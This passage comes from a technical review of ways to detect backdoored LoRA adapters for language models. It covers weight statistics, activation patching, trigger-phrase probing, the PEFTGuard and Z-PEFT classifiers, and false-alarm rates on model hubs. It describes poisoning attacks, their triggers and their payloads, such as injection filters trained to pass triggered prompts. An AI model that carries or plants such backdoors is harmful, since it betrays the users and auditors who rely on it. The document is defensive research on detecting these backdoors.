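where σ_pre belongs to the pretrained matrix and σ_Δ to the update. The other three numbers lie between 0 and 1. They measure how strong the backdoor is (ρ_bd), how well the update supports the correct label on clean inputs (ρ_cl), and how much the trigger can disturb that support (ρ_tr). With made-up values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and singular values of 20 and 0.5, the threshold is 40. The common choice α = r gives a scale of only 1. (As stated, the theorem assumes only that the backdoor has at least the strength ρ_bd. For the conclusion to follow, it must be no stronger than that.)

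In an experiment with a LLaMA model that judged film reviews, multiplying a trained update by increasingly large factors had little effect on the attack success rate at first, then reduced it sharply. At a factor of 128, accuracy on clean reviews also fell.

None of this compares a poisoned adapter with a clean one, so it can't show that backdoors dominate updates, but it does affect how an auditor should treat merged weights. By a standard result, adding ΔW to W₀ can't change any singular value by more than the largest singular value of ΔW. If the update is weak, the merged matrix will have almost the same singular values as the base model, and the auditor will have to subtract W₀ before measuring anything. An update too weak to overwrite an old backdoor may still be strong enough to plant a new one, since an attacker can train it directly on the trigger.

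### Norms in a poisoned classifier

Lelle's comparison is much better controlled. His clean and poisoned adapters start from the same base model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, learn the same injection-filtering task from the same ordinary examples, and train for the same 200 steps. Each adapter updates all seven projections in all 28 layers, or 196 matrices.

For each of these updates he computed ‖BA‖_F / √(dk), the root mean square of its entries, so that matrices of different shapes could be compared. He also computed the ratio of the size of B to the size of A and several measures of how evenly the singular values were spread. He then summarized the 196 values of each measure by averages, extremes and standard deviations, which gave 19 statistics per adapter. The statistic that best separated poisoned adapters from clean ones was the standard deviation of the 196 norms, which measures how unevenly the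 adapter's changes were spread over the model. Its AUC was 1.000 on four clean adapters and 30 poisoned ones, each trained on 15 to 24 poisoned examples.

Four clean and 30 poisoned adapters give 120 pairs to rank. The average norm of the MLP updates had an AUC of 0.992, meaning it misranked one pair. The differences among the best few statistics are therefore far too small to establish which is best.

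The gap between the groups is also narrower than Lelle suggests. In units of 10⁻⁴, the clean adapters scored from 1.024 to 1.052 and the poisoned ones from 1.062 to 1.119. The gap of 0.010 is about a third of the clean group's range of 0.028, but he describes it as roughly ten times the clean group's spread. He set the threshold at the highest of the four clean scores, so a fifth clean adapter from the same process would have a one in five chance of exceeding it and being wrongly flagged. He also chose the statistic, set the threshold and measured the result on the same 34 adapters, while WSD had a separate test set.

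The perfect separation is still unlikely to be luck. If the statistic had nothing to do with poisoning and the 34 adapters were independent, all four clean adapters would rank at the bottom about once in 46,000 times, which is rare even allowing for 19 attempts. (They aren't fully independent, because the 30 poisoned adapters share three random seeds.) What the statistic detects is less certain, as some of his other adapters show:

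| Poisoned examples | Attack success rate | Spread of norms (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 1.024–1.052 (4 adapters) |
| 3 | 0% | 1.060 |
| 5 | 0% | 1.101 |
| 10 | 1.7% | 1.113 |
| 15 | 31% (mean of 3 runs) | 1.072–1.086 (4 adapters) |
| 20 | 73% (mean of 3 runs) | 1.078–1.088 (4 adapters) |
| 25 | 100% | 1.111 |
| 50 | 100% | 1.133 |

The adapters with three, five and ten poisoned examples have no working backdoor, yet all three score above every clean adapter. The one with ten also scores higher than all the listed adapters with 15 or 20, whose backdoors work at least some of the time. The statistic therefore seems to reflect something about training on poisoned data rather than the backdoor itself. One possible cause is that the poisoned examples are injections labelled "benign", and fitting these exceptions to the usual rule may require larger changes in some matrices. Adapters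 trained on the same number of mislabelled injections without a trigger would test this, but the study includes no such adapters.

### Did concentration really fail?

Lelle calls the concentration hypothesis decisively rejected, but the results for spectral entropy, a measure of concentration, fit the hypothesis. Entropy was lower in the poisoned adapters, as the hypothesis predicts, with an AUC of 0.917 when averaged over the MLP updates and 0.808 over all 196 updates. Other measures of concentration, such as the ratio of the largest singular value to the average, had AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64, close to chance.

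These results are compatible. If singular values of 3, 2, 2 and 1 change to 3, 3, 1 and 1, the largest still makes up 37.5% of the total, but the entropy falls from 1.32 to 1.26. A poisoned update may similarly shift strength from its weaker directions to several stronger ones without any one standing out. So the evidence counts against a single dominant direction, at least in this type of adapter, but not against a mild narrowing of the update.

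The relative size of B and A had an AUC of 0.867, but an uploader can set that ratio at will by rescaling the two factors.

### Other base models

The norm statistics generalized poorly to two other models. The table gives AUCs for some of the same statistics for each model. Higher norms, lower entropy and a lower attention-to-MLP ratio count as signs of poisoning.

| Statistic | Qwen 1.5B (4 clean, 30 poisoned) | Qwen 7B (4 clean, 19 poisoned) | Llama 1B (3 clean, 3 poisoned) |
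|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of norms over matrices | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.556 |
| Mean norm, all matrices | 0.983 | 0.684 | 1.000 |
| Mean norm, MLP | 0.992 | 0.697 | 1.000 |
| Mean norm, attention | 0.900 | 0.605 | 1.000 |
| Attention-to-MLP norm ratio | 0.992 | 0.526 | 0.778 |
| Mean entropy, MLP | 0.917 | 0.658 | 0.778 |

On the 7B model, the backdoors worked with fewer poisoned examples, but the difference in weights between clean and poisoned adapters nearly disappeared. In units of 10⁻⁵, the spread of norms ranged from 5.78 to 6.32 in the clean adapters and from 5.73 to 6.42 in the poisoned ones. The random seed affected the spread more than poisoning did. Adapters trained with seed 1 had spreads between 5.73 and 6.00 regardless of the number of poisoned examples, and those trained with seed 42 had spreads between 6.23 and 6.42. Poisoning shifted the average spread by about a quarter of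 the clean group's standard deviation, compared with about four standard deviations on the small model.

Lelle attributes this noise to the adapter's random starting values, but in his experiments the same seed also determines the order of the training examples and which injections are poisoned. An auditor can't easily correct for the noise, because the right comparison is a clean adapter trained from the same seed, which requires the seed and the original data. Even the AUC of 0.645 may be too high, because the four adapters with the most poison all used seed 42, which gave high scores with or without poison.

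On Llama 3.2 1B, the spread of norms failed, but four other statistics had an AUC of 1.000. Lelle presents this as a recovery of the method with a different feature. With three adapters in each group, however, a meaningless statistic has a one in ten chance of separating them perfectly in one direction or the other, so about two of 19 unrelated statistics would do so by chance. Three of the four statistics are averages over overlapping sets of norms, so together they amount to little more than one result.

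The two models also learned different backdoors from the same poisoned data. Qwen 1.5B responded to "RFC", while Llama 1B responded to the opening "per". Llama passed 85 to 90% of injections that began with the nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", because its tokenizer splits the first word into pieces beginning with "per". Lelle hypothesizes that a narrow trigger may concentrate the changes in a few matrices, raising the spread of norms, while a broad one may raise norms throughout the model. That would explain why different statistics worked on the two models.

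### Where the backdoor acts

The MLP in these models has three matrices. The gate and up projections process the incoming vector, and the down projection turns the result into the MLP's output. In the poisoned adapters for Qwen 1.5B, average norms were 1.9 to 2.9% higher than in clean ones for these three matrices and 0.4 to 1.4% higher for the four attention matrices. The difference was largest for the gate projection.

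To find out which matrices the backdoor relies on, Lelle used activation patching, which replaces some of one model's internal values with values recorded from another. He ran the clean adapter on 30 injections with the trigger in front and recorded the output of one kind of projection over four consecutive layers. He then ran the poisoned adapter on the same prompts, inserted the recorded values at those layers, and counted how many injections still passed as benign. He repeated this for all 25 possible positions of the four-layer window. Without patching, 22 of the 30 injections passed as benign.

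Patching the down projection at layers 18 to 21 reduced the count to one. Patching the gate projection left three at best, at layers 17 to 20, and patching the attention value projection never brought the count below 14. So the backdoor depends heavily on the MLP outputs in the later half of the model. An auditor who ranked matrices by how much they had changed would have put the down projection third, even though patching it reduced the count most.

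The experiment supports less than Lelle claims. He calls the value projection causally uninvolved, but patching it still produced a fall from 22 to 14, and he did not patch the query, key or output projections. More importantly, patching replaced the whole output of a projection, including the effect of anything earlier in the model. If the adapter's attention updates detected the trigger and passed a signal to the MLP, patching the down projection would block that signal too. The result therefore shows the route the backdoor's effect takes through the model, but not which updates contain the backdoor. Switching off only the MLP updates, and then only the attention updates, would test this more directly. The comparison also involved only one clean and one poisoned adapter.

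### Testing with phrases instead

Lelle's behavioural detector transferred better. It puts each of about 20 phrases in front of known injections and records how often the adapted model labels the injections benign. The first score is the average of these rates over all the phrases. The second is the gap between the highest rate and the average, which picks out a backdoor that responds to only one phrase. On Qwen 1.5B, a gap of more than 0.025 flagged every poisoned adapter and no clean one, provided the phrases included other RFC citations.

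The same threshold separated clean from poisoned adapters on the 7B model and Llama 1B. On the 7B model, the one clean adapter scored 0.016 and the six poisoned ones scored from 0.38 to 0.85. On Llama 1B, the clean adapter scored 0.012 and the three poisoned ones scored at least 0.17. The Qwen 1.5B adapter with five poisoned examples had no working backdoor, and this detector, unlike the weight statistic, gave it a score typical of a clean adapter.

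But the claim that the threshold transfers without false alarms is based on only two clean adapters. In the experiment with a second trigger, on the original 1.5B model, a clean adapter scored 0.031 and would have been flagged, though that test used a larger set of 45 phrases, which may have raised the score. When Lelle removed every phrase resembling the second trigger, the clean adapter scored 0.029 and the poisoned ones scored 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, so the gap no longer distinguished them. The average success rate did slightly better, clearly flagging two of the three poisoned adapters.

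The detector also benefits from a payload that is easy to recognize. A filter with two labels can fail in only one way that helps an attacker, so the auditor knows which wrong answer to count. An auditor testing a general chatbot would have to recognize a harmful response without knowing what the attacker wanted the model to do.

### Why the two studies disagree

The share of poisoned examples is the easiest explanation to set aside, because the two studies used overlapping ranges. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues poisoned 1%, 3% and 5% of the examples, and the share for the 30 poisoned adapters in Lelle's main comparison was between 2.7% and 4.2%.

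The choice of matrices is a more likely explanation. Adapters that update only the attention part of one layer can't store a backdoor in the MLP, so everything training adds must go into four matrices, while Lelle's adapters could spread it over 196. Most of his concentration statistics are also averages over many matrices, so a strongly concentrated update in one or two would barely change them. He did not compute the kurtosis of the entries, which had the largest coefficient in the earlier version of WSD. To some extent, then, the two studies measured different statistics on different matrices, but they agree that the later layers matter more than the early ones.

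The payload may also matter. In the example from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, the payload is "HACKED", a word unrelated to the ordinary task. They found that, at the higher poison rates, the strongest direction of the output-projection update in Llama tended to point towards that kind of word. In Lelle's filter, the payload is one of the two labels that every adapter for the task must already produce. Such a backdoor could reuse directions that the ordinary task needs anyway, leaving no new direction to stand out. This is plausible, but neither study tested it by varying only the payload.

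Differences in the comparison groups could account for much of the rest. Lelle's groups differ only in the poison and the random seed, and the difference he found is small and depends on the base model. WSD classifies adapters perfectly in three families, but the difference it exploits may include a difference in tasks. WSD was also trained on 100 poisoned adapters of the same kinds as those in its test, so its score measures how well it detects known attacks. Its classifier combines 20 numbers, so it could also find patterns that no single statistic reveals, perhaps even through the seed noise on the 7B model. Lelle could not have tried such a classifier with 23 adapters, because 20 coefficients and a constant can separate almost any 23 points, whether or not there is a real difference.

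A direct test would be to train clean and poisoned adapters on identical data, some updating only the attention part of one layer and others updating matrices throughout the model, with both kinds of payload and many seeds. If concentration rose only in the single-layer adapters, the choice of matrices would explain the disagreement, and if it rose only when the payload was a new word, the type of payload would explain it. If WSD's accuracy fell sharply when clean and poisoned adapters shared the same tasks, much of its perfect score would have come from recognizing datasets. Lelle lists varying the adapted matrices as future work.

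## Classifiers trained on large collections of adapters

An auditor who doesn't know which statistic reveals a backdoor can train a classifier on many labeled adapters to distinguish backdoored ones from clean ones. *Learning on LoRAs* listed detecting harmful fine-tunes as one use of networks that take adapter weights as input. At the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Sun and colleagues presented PADBench, a large collection of adapters built for this purpose, and a detector called PEFTGuard. Pitzalis and colleagues then used the same collection to train a much smaller detector, Z-PEFT. Both detectors are nearly perfect on the attacks in their training data, but a hub is likely to contain attacks missing from that data.

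### The adapters in PADBench

PADBench contains 13,300 adapters, 5,900 clean and 7,400 poisoned. Most settings have 250 of each. For each adapter, Sun and colleagues drew a random sample from a dataset and fine-tuned a model on it. If the adapter was meant to be poisoned, 5% of the examples contained a trigger. Clean and poisoned adapters therefore learn the same task, which avoids the main doubt about the data behind WSD.

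| Attack | Trigger | Payload |
|---|---|---|
| RIPPLES | A rare word such as "cf" or "tq" | A fixed label: "World" for news items (the AG News dataset), "positive" for film reviews (IMDB) |
| InsertSent | A fixed sentence | The same labels, or the answer "idiot" in question answering (SQuAD) |
| Syntactic | Text rewritten to fit one sentence structure | The same labels as RIPPLES |
| StyleBkd | Text rewritten in a biblical style | The same labels as RIPPLES |
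| Alpaca | The word "SolidGoldMagikarp" | Toxic text |
| Hard | A sentence that mentions Manchester United | Toxic text |

The base models are seven language models, from RoBERTa-base to Llama-2-13B, along with one image classifier and one model that takes both images and text. The collection is less varied than its size suggests, because about 8,300 of the adapters use the Hard dataset and its single trigger, and differ only in base model, adapter method, rank or choice of matrices. In the standard setting, an adapter updates the query and value matrices of every layer at rank 256, sixteen times the rank in the WSD study. No adapter in PADBench updates the MLP, where Lelle found the strongest effects.

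An adapter is labeled "poisoned" if its training data was poisoned, whether or not the backdoor works. The average attack success rate is at least 93% for standard LoRA adapters on Llama-2-7B, but only 48% on Flan-T5-XL and 11% for AdaLoRA adapters. Sun and colleagues included weak backdoors on purpose, because even an occasional toxic answer is a risk. Since the label depends on the training data, a classifier could learn to recognize unusual training examples rather than the backdoor. In StyleBkd, for instance, only the poisoned adapters were trained on biblical prose. Adapters trained on the same prose with correct labels would show how much this matters, but PADBench has none.

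### How PEFTGuard classifies an adapter

PEFTGuard applies no summary statistics and works on the full updates:

1. Multiply B by A to rebuild the query and value updates in each layer.
2. Stack the updates in layer order. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers and matrices of size 4,096, so the result is a block of 64 × 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, or just over a billion.
3. Pass the block through a convolutional layer, which slides a small set of learned weights across the matrices and reduces their size.
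4. Pass the reduced block through ordinary fully connected layers, which output "clean" or "poisoned".

The classifier takes the product BA as input, so its output doesn't depend on which pair of factors the file contains. Sun and colleagues needed the convolution because fully connected layers would have far too many weights if they took a billion inputs directly. The choice is a little surprising because convolutions suit images, where neighbouring pixels are usually related, but neighbouring entries of a weight matrix have no such relation beyond sharing an attention head.

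The classifier's accuracy depends a good deal on how it reduces the block. On AG News adapters, accuracy was 98% with the convolution, 89% when taking the largest entry in each region, and 50% when averaging each region (AUC 0.742). Positive and negative entries largely cancel in an average, so the useful differences probably lie in fine detail that averaging removes.

For each setting, Sun and colleagues used 80% of the adapters for training (including a tenth of these for validation) and 20% for testing. With 250 clean and 250 poisoned adapters, the test set has 100, so each mistake lowers accuracy by one percentage point. Across eleven combinations of dataset and attack on Llama-2-7B, average accuracy ranged from 98.3% to 100%, and AUC was at least 0.984. A classifier trained on only 100 adapters reached 97%. An older detector, MNTD, which runs the suspect model on a learned set of queries,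 scored 88% on RoBERTa adapters for film reviews and 51% on Hard.

PEFTGuard also had an AUC of 1.000 on all seven language models, but Sun and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each. The block's shape depends on the number of layers in the model and the size of its matrices, and a classifier built for one shape can't accept another. They mention an attempt to shrink all blocks to a common size but give no figures, and they leave transfer to unknown base models for future work.

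### Transfer to another attack

The results are much worse when the training and test attacks differ. All adapters in the table are for Llama-2-7B and AG News. Each cell gives accuracy and AUC, averaged over three training runs.

| Trained on | Tested on InsertSent | Tested on RIPPLES | Tested on Syntactic | Tested on StyleBkd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 98%, 0.996 | 54%, 0.851 | 54%, 0.892 | 64%, 0.965 |
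| RIPPLES | 50%, 0.670 | 100%, 1.000 | 50%, 0.722 | 50%, 0.662 |
| Syntactic | 61%, 0.845 | 57%, 0.828 | 99%, 0.998 | 95%, 0.986 |
| StyleBkd | 50%, 0.718 | 50%, 0.795 | 50%, 0.849 | 100%, 1.000 |

Half of the adapters in each test set are poisoned, so a classifier that labels every adapter the same way has an accuracy of 50%. Six of the twelve transfers had exactly that accuracy. Only the classifier trained on Syntactic and tested on StyleBkd did well. Both attacks rewrite whole passages by machine, which may leave similar traces in the weights, but the classifier trained on StyleBkd failed on Syntactic.

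The AUCs are much higher than the accuracies. A classifier trained on InsertSent ranked a StyleBkd adapter above a clean one 96.5% of the time, yet classified only 64% of adapters correctly. Most of the poisoned adapters must have scored higher than most of the clean ones but fallen on the same side of the threshold. That was probably the "clean" side, because the four AG News attacks share one set of 250 clean adapters, so the classifier had already been trained on clean adapters of exactly this kind and only the poisoned ones were new.

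An auditor could therefore improve the verdicts without any examples of the new attack by choosing a threshold that only a few clean adapters exceed. That would probably work in PADBench, where the clean adapters in training and testing come from the same source. On a hub, clean adapters for unfamiliar tasks might also score above the threshold.

Sun and colleagues instead changed how the classifier learns. They trained it on three attacks, adding contrastive training and model fusion, and tested it on the fourth. Contrastive training encourages the network to give similar internal representations to adapters with the same label and different ones to adapters with different labels. Since all three attacks have the label "poisoned", this encourages the network to find features they share. Model fusion averages the weights of three classifiers trained on the same data, which tends to cancel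 the peculiarities of a single training run.

With both techniques, accuracy on the held-out attack was 95% for StyleBkd, 93% for InsertSent, 91% for Syntactic and 90% for RIPPLES. The AUCs ranged from 0.922 to 0.993, with a mean of 0.963. In three of the four cases, accuracy on the known attacks was lower than before, at 93 to 95%. With 100 adapters in a test set, an observed accuracy of 90% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 83% to 95%.

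Tests with Syntactic held out suggest what each technique contributed:

| Training attacks | Contrastive training | Classifiers averaged | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Yes | None | 68% | 0.972 |
| Three | No | 3 | 74% | 0.936 |
| Three | Yes | 2 | 85% | 0.988 |
| Three | Yes | 3 | 91% | 0.993 |
| Two | Yes | 3 | 50–59% | 0.815–0.973 |

Contrastive training alone ranked the adapters well. Adding fusion raised the AUC by only 0.021 but the accuracy by 23 points, so fusion mainly aligned the scores with the threshold. Three training attacks worked much better than two, but Sun and colleagues did not test four or five. The figures may be too favourable. If Sun and colleagues chose three classifiers over two because of these results, the held-out attack influenced the design and was no longer entirely unseen.

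### Z-PEFT

Pitzalis and colleagues hypothesize that a classifier with access to every entry of an update will learn details of particular triggers, and that one restricted to spectral statistics will generalize better. Their 16 statistics per attention head, for the query update, the value update and the sum of the two, reduce a Llama-2-7B adapter to

32 layers × 32 heads × 3 updates × 16 statistics = 49,152 numbers,

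or about one for every 22,000 in PEFTGuard's block. Z-PEFT standardizes each number and feeds them all to a logistic regression, the same kind of classifier as in WSD.

The regression has enough coefficients to fit even random labels, so Pitzalis and colleagues add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients, which favours small coefficients spread over many statistics. They choose the penalty's strength by cross-validation. For each candidate strength, they repeatedly train on part of the training set and measure the AUC on the rest, then keep the strength with the highest average AUC.

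They first repeated the transfer tests with one training attack. Z-PEFT had a mean AUC of 0.872 over the twelve transfers, compared with 0.815 for PEFTGuard, and did better in eight of them. (Their text treats the columns of the results table as test attacks, but the PEFTGuard figures come unchanged from a table in which the columns are training attacks. With the figures turned round to match, Z-PEFT still leads in eight cases, and the means stay the same.)

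They then trained on three AG News attacks at once and tested on the fourth. The table gives the AUCs, along with those for PEFTGuard's fused version from the original study by Sun and colleagues.

| Held-out attack | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard, 24-hour limit | PEFTGuard, fused | WSD, five statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.366 |
| RIPPLES | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.946 | 0.445 |
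| Syntactic | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.993 | 0.460 |
| StyleBkd | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.989 | 0.602 |
| Mean | 0.943 | 0.840 | 0.963 | 0.468 |

Pitzalis and colleagues also report accuracies of 89 to 97% for Z-PEFT, but these aren't comparable with PEFTGuard's. They set the threshold so that the number of flagged adapters equals the number of poisoned ones in the test set, which an auditor would not know. They acknowledge this and describe the figures as a measure of how well the scores separate poisoned adapters from clean ones. The figures also depend on the proportion of poisoned adapters in the test set. WSD has an accuracy of 62% on InsertSent with an AUC of 0.366, which would be impossible with this kind of threshold if half the adapters were poisoned.

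### Was the comparison fair to PEFTGuard?

Pitzalis and colleagues conclude that Z-PEFT performs best among detectors that read only the weights. It did in their experiment, but they stopped training PEFTGuard after 24 hours, when it had gone through the training data almost three times. The version of PEFTGuard they tested also had neither contrastive training nor fusion.

There is good evidence that the shortened training hurt PEFTGuard. On each of the four attacks, it did worse after 24 hours of training on three other attacks than it had in the original study after training on the single other attack that worked best. On StyleBkd, for example, its AUC was 0.884 after training on three attacks and 0.986 after training on Syntactic alone. Insufficient training is the simpler explanation, though more varied data could conceivably make a classifier worse.

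The fused version's mean AUC is 0.02 higher than Z-PEFT's. It scores higher on RIPPLES and Syntactic, lower on InsertSent, and the same on StyleBkd. The two studies probably split the adapters differently, so this gap is weak evidence about which method is better. Z-PEFT gets roughly the same result with a far smaller input and a much simpler classifier, which is a strong point in its favour. This also weakens the case for inspecting every entry of the update, since 16 numbers per head seem to retain most of the information that helps detect an unseen attack.

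### What happened to WSD?

Pitzalis and colleagues obtained the AUC of 0.468 with the earlier version of WSD, so it does not refute the current version. They describe a method with one summed matrix and five statistics, which matches the first paper by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, whereas the current version uses 20 numbers.

WSD was also designed for adapters that apparently update only one layer. A PADBench adapter for Llama-2-7B updates all 32, so the backdoor could act mainly outside layer 21. In the first WSD paper, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues warn that even at rank 32 the backdoor blends into the rest of the update. The AG News adapters have rank 256. PADBench adapters also lack two of the four attention updates.

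WSD also failed on attacks it had been trained on. When Pitzalis and colleagues trained and tested it on RIPPLES, the AUC was 0.452. For Syntactic and StyleBkd, training on other attacks gave AUCs between 0.44 and 0.45. Training on Syntactic itself gave 0.413 for that attack, slightly worse than training on a different one. Either the five statistics at layer 21 contain almost no sign of these backdoors, or the method was a poor fit for the data in some other way. An auditor has no reason to expect WSD's perfect score on adapters that update the whole model, although the version with 20 numbers still needs to be tested on PADBench.

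### The Alpaca attack

In a harder experiment, Pitzalis and colleagues trained one Z-PEFT classifier on adapters from many datasets, attacks, adapter methods and ranks, leaving out one configuration at a time. The AUC for the held-out AG News attacks ranged from 0.878 to 0.998. For Hard at rank 256, it was 0.887 when the training data included the same attack at other ranks. For Alpaca, it was only 0.635.

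When the training data included other Alpaca adapters, both PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT reached an AUC of 1.000, so Alpaca is not inherently difficult to detect. Hard adapters were poor training examples for detecting Alpaca, even though the two attacks have the same payload and closely related datasets. Pitzalis and colleagues attribute this to the different style of attack.

Another possible explanation involves the clean adapters. In the AG News tests, the held-out attack shares its clean adapters with the other three attacks, so the classifier has already been trained on clean AG News adapters. It may also have been trained on the same attack for IMDB film reviews, since PADBench contains all four attacks for that dataset. Alpaca has its own 250 clean adapters, and leaving out the configuration presumably removes them too. The classifier is then tested on a new attack and new clean adapters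 together, as it would be on a hub. If this explanation is right, 0.635 is a better guide to performance on unfamiliar adapters than 0.943, though it comes from a single configuration. Adding clean Alpaca adapters to the training data, without any poisoned ones, would show which explanation is correct.

### Statistics that drive the verdicts

Z-PEFT is a logistic regression, so its classifications are easy to break down by statistic. Each statistic contributes its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. Pitzalis and colleagues added up these contributions by type of statistic and found that concentration, kurtosis, entropy and the two measures of effective dimension accounted for most of the total. The individual singular values and the norms generally contributed less.

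In PADBench, the shape of an update's spectrum seems to matter more than its size, which bears on the disagreement over whether a backdoor shows in the update's concentration or its norm. Lelle may still be right about his adapters, which also updated the MLP. The statistics also overlap heavily, so their separate shares are as hard to interpret as WSD's coefficients.

No layer or head dominated, but the value updates contributed more than the query updates. The top 10% of combinations of layer, head, update and statistic accounted for about 55% of the total contribution, and the top 20% for about 95%. A detector that examines only one layer would miss much of this information, which is consistent with the poor results for WSD. Pitzalis and colleagues caution that the breakdown describes how their classifier labels adapters, not how a backdoor changes the weights.

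### Reversed rankings on AdaLoRA

Both detectors transfer well between some adapter methods, but not to AdaLoRA, which lets each update have a different rank. Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on ordinary LoRA adapters with the Hard attack and found accuracies of at least 99% on QLoRA, LoRA+ and DoRA. Z-PEFT, trained on every method except the one tested, had an AUC of at least 0.992 on LoRA and the same three variants. On AdaLoRA, PEFTGuard had an accuracy of 50% and an AUC of 0.000, and Z-PEFT had an AUC of 0.263.

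An AUC of 0 means that every clean adapter scored higher than every poisoned one. The detector's scores do separate the two groups, but in the wrong direction.

Suppose, for illustration, that a detector relies on concentration. In its training data, clean adapters have a concentration of 0.5 and poisoned ones 0.7, so it flags everything above 0.6. If clean AdaLoRA adapters have a concentration of 0.4 and poisoned ones 0.3, the ranking is reversed and the AUC is 0. All of them fall below the threshold, so the detector labels them all clean and is correct for half of them. This would produce the 50% accuracy and 0.000 AUC that Sun and colleagues observed.

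Reversing the scores would give a perfect detector for these AdaLoRA adapters. However, an auditor would need labelled AdaLoRA adapters to know that the scores need reversing, and it would be simpler to train a new classifier on them. Sun and colleagues trained one and reached 100% accuracy. The configuration file names the adapter method, so an auditor can at least refuse to score adapters whose method was absent from the training data.

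Both groups suggest that AdaLoRA's variable ranks cause the reversal. Low rank alone can't explain it, because the LoRA+ adapters in PADBench also have rank 8 and did not cause this problem. The AdaLoRA backdoors were also much weaker, working on only 11% of triggered prompts, compared with 64% for LoRA+. Even so, a classifier trained on AdaLoRA adapters separates the poisoned ones perfectly from the clean ones. As with Lelle's failed backdoors, the weights seem to show that training included poisoned examples even when the model hardly learned the attack. Testing AdaLoRA adapters with a high attack success rate would show whether the weak backdoors contribute to the reversal.

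### Computing cost

Pitzalis and colleagues measured the computing resources that the three detectors used in the AG News experiment, on machines with 56 logical processor cores and about 120 GiB of memory.

| | WSD | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, including preparation of the data | 1.45 minutes | 30.7 minutes | 24 hours (stopped) |
| Scoring the test set | 0.67 minutes | 13.6 minutes | about 1.2 hours |

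PEFTGuard's block for one adapter takes up about 4 GiB, so the blocks for 850 training adapters would need 3.3 TiB of memory. Pitzalis and colleagues had to load them from storage repeatedly, which accounts for much of the 24-hour training time. A group with more memory could train PEFTGuard faster. The Z-PEFT statistics for the same adapters fit into a 164 MiB file.

Z-PEFT took 26.8 minutes to compute the singular values for its training set, or about two seconds per adapter, and 3.9 minutes to choose and fit the classifier. At about two seconds each, one machine could process 100,000 similar adapters in a little over two days. Making the training data probably takes more work, since each new base model needs its own collection of clean and poisoned adapters.

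### False alarms on a large hub

Speed is not the main obstacle to screening a hub. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 adapters are poisoned. A detector with a false-positive rate of 2% flags

0.02 × 99,990 ≈ 2,000

clean adapters. If it also catches all ten poisoned ones, about one flagged adapter in 200 is poisoned. Nobody knows how many poisoned adapters a real hub contains, but when they are rare, the number of false alarms depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate.

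Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found a false-alarm rate of 2% for the first version of WSD, on only 50 clean adapters. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false alarms among n clean adapters is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 50, this chance falls to 5% when p is 5.8%, so even a detector that made no mistakes in a test of this size has an upper limit of nearly 6% on its true rate. The table gives the same kind of limit for other results, along with the number of false alarms each limit would mean in the example.

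| Clean adapters tested | Flagged | Upper limit on the rate | False alarms at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 9.1% | 9,100 |
| 50 | 0 | 5.8% | 5,800 |
| 5,900 | 0 | 0.05% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.01% | 10 |

The third row corresponds to a detector that raises no false alarms on PADBench's clean adapters. A detector would have to classify about 30,000 clean adapters without a false alarm to show that its false alarms would not outnumber the ten poisoned adapters.

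An AUC doesn't show how well a classifier would work for a hub either, because it averages over all thresholds and a hub can use only the strictest. Z-PEFT's mean AUC is 0.943. If the scores of clean and poisoned adapters followed normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold with a 2% false-positive rate would catch about 57% of the poisoned adapters, but one with a 0.01% rate would catch only about 7%, or fewer than one in the example. The real scores may follow other distributions, so these figures are only a rough guide.

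A detector can still be useful for deciding which adapters to examine more closely. Reducing 100,000 candidates to 2,000 makes it practical to run each remaining model on test phrases, as Lelle did. If that second test also had a false-positive rate of 2%, and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 40 clean adapters would remain. But this calculation assumes that clean adapters on the hub resemble those used to evaluate the detectors. Sun, Pitzalis, Puertolas Merenciano and their colleagues all measured false positives on adapters that researchers had trained in large batches for a few tasks. Public adapters come from thousands of people with different data, settings and levels of skill, and the false-positive rate on those adapters is unknown.

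## Splitting an adapter into directions and reading them

An auditor could try to find out what a suspicious adapter does by interpreting the components of its SVD one at a time. This works only if training puts different behaviours into different components, which is not mathematically guaranteed.

### From an output direction to a list of words

Each piece of an update adds σₖ(vₖ·x)uₖ to the output for an incoming vector x. It is said to read from its input direction vₖ and write to its output direction uₖ. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares similar terms, built from the rows of A and the columns of B, to conditional steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal state in proportion to how well that state matches a chosen concept. At rank 1, changing the factors can only rescale one vector by c and the other by 1/c.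 At higher ranks, the rows and columns depend more heavily on the choice of factors, so singular directions are the safer starting point.

Output directions are easier to interpret than input directions because the model already contains a table for converting internal vectors into words. A transformer keeps one running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its results to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies this vector by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get a score for every possible next token. Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, apply the same step to an output direction:

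z = W_U(γ ⊙ u),

where γ holds the scaling factors of the model's final normalization step and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The tokens with the highest scores in z are the ones that u favours. Researchers call this technique the logit lens.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, with the rows (1, 1) for "HACKED", (1, −1) for "the" and (−1, 0) for "yes". If u = (0.8, 0.6) and every scaling factor is 1, the scores are 1.4, 0.2 and −0.8, so u favours "HACKED". But if vₖ·x is negative, the piece subtracts u and favours "yes". The SVD also leaves the sign of u arbitrary, so the auditor has to look at both the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring tokens.

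Of the seven matrices in a layer, only the attention output projection and the MLP down projection add their results directly to the residual stream. The output directions of the other five updates lie in different spaces, so W_U cannot be meaningfully applied to them. A word list also does not account for later layers, which may transform or cancel what the direction adds. The list therefore only suggests how the direction affects behaviour, and an auditor would have to remove or change the direction to learn whether the behaviour depends on it.

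### A readable payload

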